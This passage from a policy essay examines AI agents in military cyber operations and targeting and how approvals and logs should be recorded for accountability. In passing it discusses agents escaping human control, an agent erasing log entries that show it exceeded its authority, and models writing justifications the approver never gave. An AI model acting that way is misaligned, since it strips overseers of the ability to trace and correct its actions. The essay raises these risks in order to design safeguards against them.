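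Haste is most dangerous when the attacker's identity is uncertain. Attackers may route an operation through an innocent company's computers or imitate another country's methods. An agent that retaliates within seconds could hit the wrong party, and it could not undo the attack once analysts found the mistake. The memorandum on private operators also makes officials more likely to mistake a state-backed criminal group for an independent one, because they must assume that such a group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

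The other side can misread an operation as well. Sutton described Chinese intrusions into US infrastructure as preparation for a possible conflict. China could draw the same conclusion about a US agent that was only mapping a network, since spying and preparing an attack can look alike to the target. Private operators add to the confusion. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about escalation and attribution, and Gray expects adversaries to gain extra "cover" for their own activity.

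Automation on both sides could leave officials no time to correct a misunderstanding. If two countries' agents each respond within a minute, they can complete 30 exchanges in an hour, before most governments could convene a meeting. Just Security warns that agents that escape human control during real operations could cause unplanned damage, interfere with other US operations or even start a military confrontation.

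When the approval rules loosened in 2018, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) wrote in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* that concerns about escalation "might be overblown". No war is publicly known to have started from an operation under NSPM-13, which gives their view some support, although secrecy may hide close calls. But people ran most of those operations, and the effects were usually temporary. If AI makes cyberattacks as damaging as bombing, as Bahrami and colleagues expect, the record of weaker operations will be a poor guide to how states respond.

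The strength of the case for delegation therefore depends on whose network the agent is in and what it may do there. On the Pentagon's own systems, an agent can isolate an infected computer in seconds, and if it is wrong, most of the harm falls on the Pentagon. On other networks, the emergency rule in PPD-20 is a reasonable starting point. A commander could authorise an agent in advance to interrupt an attack in progress for perhaps ten minutes, using a tested, reversible and non-lethal effect on the computers sending it. In that time, people would have to establish who owned the computers and decide whether the interruption should continue. The agent would not be authorised to name the country responsible or to retaliate against it.

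## Records that show who decided and on what basis

An AI agent that interrupts a cyberattack for ten minutes may take 100 steps in that time, and a colonel may approve 60 attacks in one shift. Nobody will remember all of these decisions. If an attack kills the wrong people, investigators need a record that shows who approved it, what that person knew, and whether the order that went out matched the approval.

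A good record can also clear a commander of blame. A commander who relied on a careful estimate that proved wrong is hard to distinguish from one who ignored a warning without evidence of what each knew at the time.

### What the record should contain

Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, derives the core of the record from the rule of proportionality. The record should show what information the system used, which options people considered or rejected, and how they weighed military advantage against civilian harm. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, propose a continuous archive of what the system did, the sequence of decisions and what operators entered. Neither article sets a technical standard, but an investigator would need at least the following:

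- What the approver saw and when. This should be a saved copy of the screen, because the database behind it may have changed since.
- The source of each fact and the date someone observed it.
- The version and settings of each model, with the exact question and answer, since asking again may produce a different one.
- The alternatives on the screen, including waiting and not attacking.
- The approver's reasons.
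- Every change after the approval, and who made it.
- The name of the person who held the authority, and the limits of any delegation.

A log of the data a system used does not show what information never reached it. The analyst's correction about the school in Minab never reached the target database, so even a perfect log of that database would have omitted it. The record should therefore also list the databases the software searched and those it could not reach.

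Model versions may soon change more often. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a May 2026 subcommittee draft, set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. It also called for a registry of each system's version history. An investigator could use the registry to find which version was running on a given day, but the registry would not cover a platform built for a single mission.

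### What each technical method proves

A time-stamped log lists events in order, such as "file opened, 14:18". It proves the order of events on one machine, as long as nobody has edited it. Comparing logs from two machines is harder. If the clock on the machine that opened the file runs three minutes fast, an approval based on that file can appear to come before the file was opened. All the machines should take their time from one source and log any difference from it.

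To reveal edits, the software can calculate a fingerprint of each entry, known as a hash. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Each new fingerprint also includes the one before it:

*new fingerprint = hash of (new entry + previous fingerprint)*

If someone alters a log entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should send the latest fingerprint to another organisation every few minutes. That organisation's copy would then expose any later change to the entries it covers.

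Content provenance applies similar methods to images and documents. A drone can sign its video as it records, and each program that crops or converts the video adds a signed note of the change. The signatures prove which device recorded the video and how it has been changed since, but not that an analyst has interpreted it correctly. A wrong database entry can have flawless provenance, although a careful reader would see from its original date that it might be outdated.

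A digital signature binds an approval to an exact text. The approving officer's identity card holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint (hash) of the order. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this card signed this order. The signature should cover the target, coordinates, weapon, time limit and version of the target file. It should also cover a unique order number, or someone could reuse a genuine earlier approval.

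A valid signature proves only that a text was signed with a particular credential, not that the colonel was holding the card, read the order or understood it. The software might also display one order and submit another for signing. A small separate device that shows the main details before the card signs would reduce that risk.

Separate storage keeps a copy of the record where the unit that made the decision cannot change or delete it. The copy proves that the record existed in that form when it arrived, but not that its contents are true. Separation matters especially for AI agents, because an agent that can write to its own log could erase a step that exceeded its authority.

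### A specimen record

This record is for the invented attack on the rocket launcher, in the version where the launcher stays beside the warehouse.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | Number 417, version 1 |
| Authority | Colonel, by written delegation from the joint force commander; up to five expected civilian deaths |
| Sources | Radar track, 09:30; heat image, 14:05; drone film, 14:10; no-strike list, clinic entry checked in March |
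| Not available | Any view of the warehouse basement |
| Software | Ranking program 4.2, harm weight 1; exact output saved |
| Seen by the approver | File version 6 opened 14:18; film played 14:19 to 14:22; recommendation shown 14:25 |
| Alternatives shown | Wait for another drone pass; attack a supply truck; do not attack |
| Forecast | Two civilian deaths, range zero to four |
| Reasons, typed by the colonel at 14:29 | "It fired this morning and can reach the town. I won't wait for another salvo. Smallest bomb only." |
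| Approval | Signed 14:31 for this launcher, at this site, with one small guided bomb, before 15:00 |
| Changes after approval | None; the order sent at 14:33 matches |
| Attack | 14:40, after the crew confirmed the launcher was still there |

The colonel's reasons are short, but they explain the decision not to wait. They do not mention the two expected deaths. An investigator should ask about that omission, since the record does not show that the colonel considered whether the deaths would be excessive.

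### How an investigator would find a fault

The investigator looks for missing sources by tracing each statement back to an observation. "Four people in the warehouse" should lead to the heat image from 14:05. If it leads only to a summary, the file has a gap. Tracing cannot reveal an observation that nobody put in the file, so the investigator also needs records from the people who collect intelligence. Suppose the drone unit's log shows that a second pass at 14:20 filmed a family entering the warehouse, but the film is not in the target file. The investigator then has to find out whether it arrived late, went to the wrong place or was left out on purpose.

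If records show that a colonel signed an approval at 14:31 but first opened the file at 14:34, the colonel may not have read it before signing. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as a slow clock, a printed copy or a briefing on someone else's screen. An investigator can check the clock records and ask who was in the room. One such case in 200 approvals may mean little, but 70 would suggest that the colonel habitually signs files without reading them.

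An order altered after signing is the easiest fault to prove. If the aircraft received coordinates two kilometres from the approved site, the order's fingerprint will not match the signature. The mismatch does not identify who made the change, so the investigator compares the two versions and finds out who had access between 14:31 and 14:33. Even a harmless correction should create version 2 and need a new signature. The aircraft's software should also check the signature before the attack and reject an order that does not match. This check cannot detect coordinates that were already wrong when the colonel signed.

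### Justifications written by AI

A language model can draft the reasons for an approval in seconds. For 1,000 attacks, officers would need about 167 hours to write the justifications themselves at ten minutes each, but about 17 hours to read and sign drafts at one minute each. The drafts may also be clearer and cite the evidence more consistently.

A record drafted by a model can include reasons the approver never had. For example, the model might write, "The commander considered a further drone pass but judged the risk to the town to be greater." If the commander never considered another pass, the sentence is false, and a court could take it as proof of a careful decision.

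Automatic drafting also makes careful and careless approvals look alike. Suppose officers write their own explanations, and 90% of those who weighed the attack before approving it write a convincing one, compared with 30% of those who approved it without weighing it. A convincing explanation is then evidence of care, because careful officers are three times as likely to write one. If a model writes every explanation and 99% are convincing in both groups, a convincing explanation is no longer evidence of care.

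Staff officers have long drafted papers for commanders to sign, and a commander who reads and corrects a draft can honestly adopt its reasons. An investigator can also ask the staff officer what the commander said before the draft was written. When a model writes the draft, it can produce a full account of a discussion that never took place.

There are several ways to keep the approver's own reasoning in the record. The times in this table are rough estimates.

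| Remedy | Extra time per approval | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the software's sentences and save the approver's edits | None | How much the approver changed | A careful reader may have had nothing to change |
| Have the approver write two sentences before seeing a draft | 45 seconds | Reasons the approver gave at the time | Officers may paste the same sentences every time |
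| Record the spoken discussion | None | Questions and doubts | People may speak less freely |
| Interview the approver afterwards | None at the time | Answers to follow-up questions | Memory fades, and the approver now knows the result |

Before approving an attack, the officer should write one sentence on what it is meant to achieve and another on why the expected harm is not excessive. Of the possible records, these two sentences give the most benefit for the time they take. They would take 45 seconds per attack, or 12.5 hours for 1,000 attacks. That is about 5% of the 14.4 minutes that each of the 20 approvers could spend on a file in the earlier workload example. Software can fill in the times, sources and weapon. Investigators can find officers who paste their reasons by searching for identical wording across records. For attacks with only seconds to decide, a voice recording is more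 realistic.

### Existing duties to keep records and investigate

The Federal Records Act already requires US agencies, including the armed forces, to document their decisions adequately and preserve the records. Pentagon Directive 2311.01 also requires personnel to report possible violations of the law of war, and the armed forces to investigate credible reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers every state obliged to investigate alleged war crimes.

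These rules do not specify what to record about an AI system's part in an approval. Investigations usually begin after someone reports harm. If a colonel signs a file without reading it and the target turns out to be correct, nobody has a reason to investigate, and the colonel may do the same with the next file.

Congress has added some AI reporting requirements, but they cover systems, not individual attacks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe a requirement in the 2026 defence act to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028, under a framework that covers how developers documented them. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by 40 specialists might not be assessed. Until the end of 2029, Congress also receives annual reports on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons.

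Intelligence agencies supply much of the target file. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* describes section 6602 of the annual defence bill, which requires these agencies to track their AI's performance, including its accountability and lawfulness. This tracking could show that a model often mislabels buildings, but not whether a particular commander relied on one of its labels.

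### The logging duty in S. 4656 and its rivals

Under Section 3 of the U.S. Senate bill S. 4656, a senior official could approve a high-consequence AI system for real missions only if the Pentagon had "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" good enough to support oversight, investigations and reviews after an operation. The main strength of this short requirement is that it covers both targeting software and cyber operations.

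The weakness of the logging duty is that it does not specify what a log must contain, how long to keep it or who may read it, and it applies "as appropriate to the application". The Pentagon might accept a log of logins and signatures that omits the film the colonel watched. The duty is also a condition of approving a system, so it does not directly penalise a unit that later switches the log off.

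Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is more specific. It would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", detailed enough to check compliance after an attack. But it covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it might not apply to a ranking program used in a headquarters. The records would also have to name a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon system. That could be a general who never saw the file, and the colonel who approved the attack might be recorded only as an operator, or not at all.

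The Senate committee's defence bill would require similar records of the data and logic used to select targets. According to Liang, it would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they reveal faults before anyone dies. If a pilot notices a playground and turns back, there are no casualties to investigate, but the target file is still wrong.

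The House Armed Services Committee draft would instead direct the Pentagon to write "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". None of these texts was law in early December 2026. Their best parts would combine well: the broad coverage of S. 4656, the detailed contents of Schiff's bill and the committee's repository, along with the name of the person who actually approved the attack.

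### Secrecy and workload

Software can save screens, versions and times automatically, so most of a good record takes officers no time to make. But investigators may have to read thousands of pages for one attack. A one-page summary like the specimen, with links to the full evidence, would make the archive usable.

A detailed record may also discourage officers from writing down doubts if they expect every one to appear in a prosecution. A commander can counter this by treating a recorded doubt as good practice and by investigating officers who never record any. Khachatryan wants the records to link each stage, from data collection to review, to identifiable people. That helps investigators trace a fault, but a long list of names can spread the blame so widely that nobody answers for the approval. The record should therefore always single out the approver.

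Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a complete record could expose an informant, the quality of a satellite's images or the conditions in which a model fails. Enemy spies would also have a strong reason to steal an archive of every attack. The armed forces can reduce the damage from a leak by storing the most sensitive details separately. The main record might read "human source, saw the launcher yesterday", with the informant's name in another system that few people can open.

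The military could make tampering with a secret record detectable without showing the record to anyone. On the day of the attack, it could give an outside body the record's cryptographic fingerprint, calculated with some random text added so that nobody can guess the contents. This would not force the military to release anything, but a court or committee that obtained the record years later could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed the record.

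These measures address most of the objections to keeping a detailed record. Even with them in place, there is a strong case for limiting who can read the record while a war continues, though that case weakens as the intelligence ages.

### Who outside the chain of command could see it

Congressional committees can demand records but may struggle to get them. By mid-June 2026 Congress had not received the investigation into the Minab strike, which the Pentagon was thought to have finished in May. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) reports that senators responded with a provision in their defence bill that would let Hegseth's office spend no more than 25% of its travel funds until he submitted "unredacted civilian harm investigations" for Minab and several other incidents. The other incidents included strikes in Yemen in April 2025,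 one of which killed at least 70 people at a port.

The senators also asked for "all relevant supporting documents". These documents matter because a report written by the command under investigation may leave out log entries that contradict it. The senators also demanded unedited video of US attacks on alleged drug boats, which had killed at least 211 people. The Pentagon had been posting selected footage, and even an authentic clip can omit the minute in which survivors became visible.

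*Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) reported on 9 December that the negotiated defence bill included oversight of the Iran war. A requirement to hand over reports would help with strikes that Congress already knows about, but less with careless approvals that caused no known harm.

Journalists and victims' families have less access. They can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can withhold classified material. Requests and lawsuits sometimes succeed. In 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm that it had obtained this way, none of which contained a finding of wrongdoing. A UN inquiry can ask for the record of a US strike but cannot compel the United States to provide it.

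The Pentagon's inspector general is the most practical outside reviewer of these records. The office has cleared staff and does not answer to the command that carried out the attack. The Secretary of Defense can block some of its inquiries on national security grounds, but Congress must then be told. With permanent access to the separate copy of the records, the inspector general could examine approvals at random without waiting for a report of harm. If 5% of approvals were given before anyone opened the file, a random sample of 50 would have about a 92% chance of including at least one such approval (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).
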